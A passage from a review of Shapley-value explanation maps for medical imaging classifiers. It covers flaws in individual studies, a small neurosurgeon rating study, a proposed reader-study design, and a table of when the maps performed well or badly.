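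The paper is also unclear about what the genetic algorithm optimized. Its printed formula gives accuracy a weight of 0.025 and the inverse of the number of areas a weight of 0.975, which would make going from 12 areas to 11 worth as much as a gain of 30 percentage points in accuracy. The text gives accuracy the larger weight, so either the formula or the text is wrong.

Zahedipour and colleagues support their list by citing earlier papers that connect each area with Alzheimer's disease, which is evidence that the list is plausible. The hippocampus, which typically shrinks early in the disease, is missing from the list, possibly because it was never a candidate. The atlas's 48 cortical areas in each hemisphere account for all 96 areas, and the hippocampus is not one of them.

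### Do the maps help clinicians?

Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons to rate 3D heatmaps for their glioma classifier by how closely the highlighted areas matched the surgeons' clinical judgement. They also interviewed two of the surgeons. The surgeons expected a good map to prioritise the MRI contrasts that matter for the task and to mark the informative features inside the tumour.

These expectations are useful for designing a display, but the ratings measure only plausibility. The study also had just six participants, so it provides little evidence of how neurosurgeons in general would respond.

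None of the 3D Shapley studies described here measured whether a map improved a clinician's diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt that it would, because a SHAP map's concentration on the chest was little better than chance at distinguishing true from false positives.

Of the 30 studies in Bhati and colleagues' review that used volumetric models, 29 showed their maps only as two-dimensional views. A reader who sees a few selected slices could miss a strong attribution elsewhere, such as one on a chest electrode when the displayed slices show a nodule. The review did not assess whether this affects diagnosis.

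A useful reader study would have clinicians assess scans under three conditions: with the model's score alone, with the score and its Shapley map, and with the score and a map from a randomised network. The last condition is necessary because any coloured map might make clinicians more trusting or more careful. The study would also have to include many scans that the model misclassifies, because if the model were nearly always right, a map that made clinicians accept every prediction would seem helpful.

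*XIMED* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2025) presents a framework that combines tests of the model with human-centred evaluation, and applies it to LIME and SHAP explanations of chest radiographs.

### When Shapley maps did well or badly

The table lists the main test results. Only three of its ten rows come from volumetric models that predict a diagnosis or a risk.

| Condition | Result | Study | Type of evidence |
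|---|---|---|---|
| *Did well* | | | |
| One visible object decides the label | h-Shap's maps overlapped best with the object | Teneggi and colleagues | 2D images |
| The task is to find CT slices with bleeding | Shapley values did about as well as the network's own slice weights | Teneggi and colleagues | 3D classifier |
| The map and the test use the same model, trained on masked images | ViT Shapley had a clear lead in deletion tests | Covert and colleagues | 2D radiographs |
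| Regions follow visible edges | ShapBPT generally beat rectangular regions | Rashid and colleagues | 2D photographs |
| Synthetic tissue replaces a few outlined nodules | Values were stable, and close to zero for control regions | Sobieski and colleagues | 3D risk model |
| The scan changes slightly | KernelSHAP maps changed less than gradient maps | Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 3D segmentation |
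| *Did badly* | | | |
| Regions are large and the test removes scattered voxels | KernelSHAP was less faithful than gradient maps | Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 3D segmentation |
| The test keeps only the top patches | SHAP lost more confidence than LIME | Yang and colleagues | 2D montages of CT, and OCT slices |
| All MRI contrasts share one set of regions | KernelSHAP couldn't show which contrast mattered | Jin and colleagues | 3D classifier |
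| A reader uses the map's focus on the chest to judge a prediction | SHAP maps were close to chance | Chapagai and colleagues | 2D radiographs |
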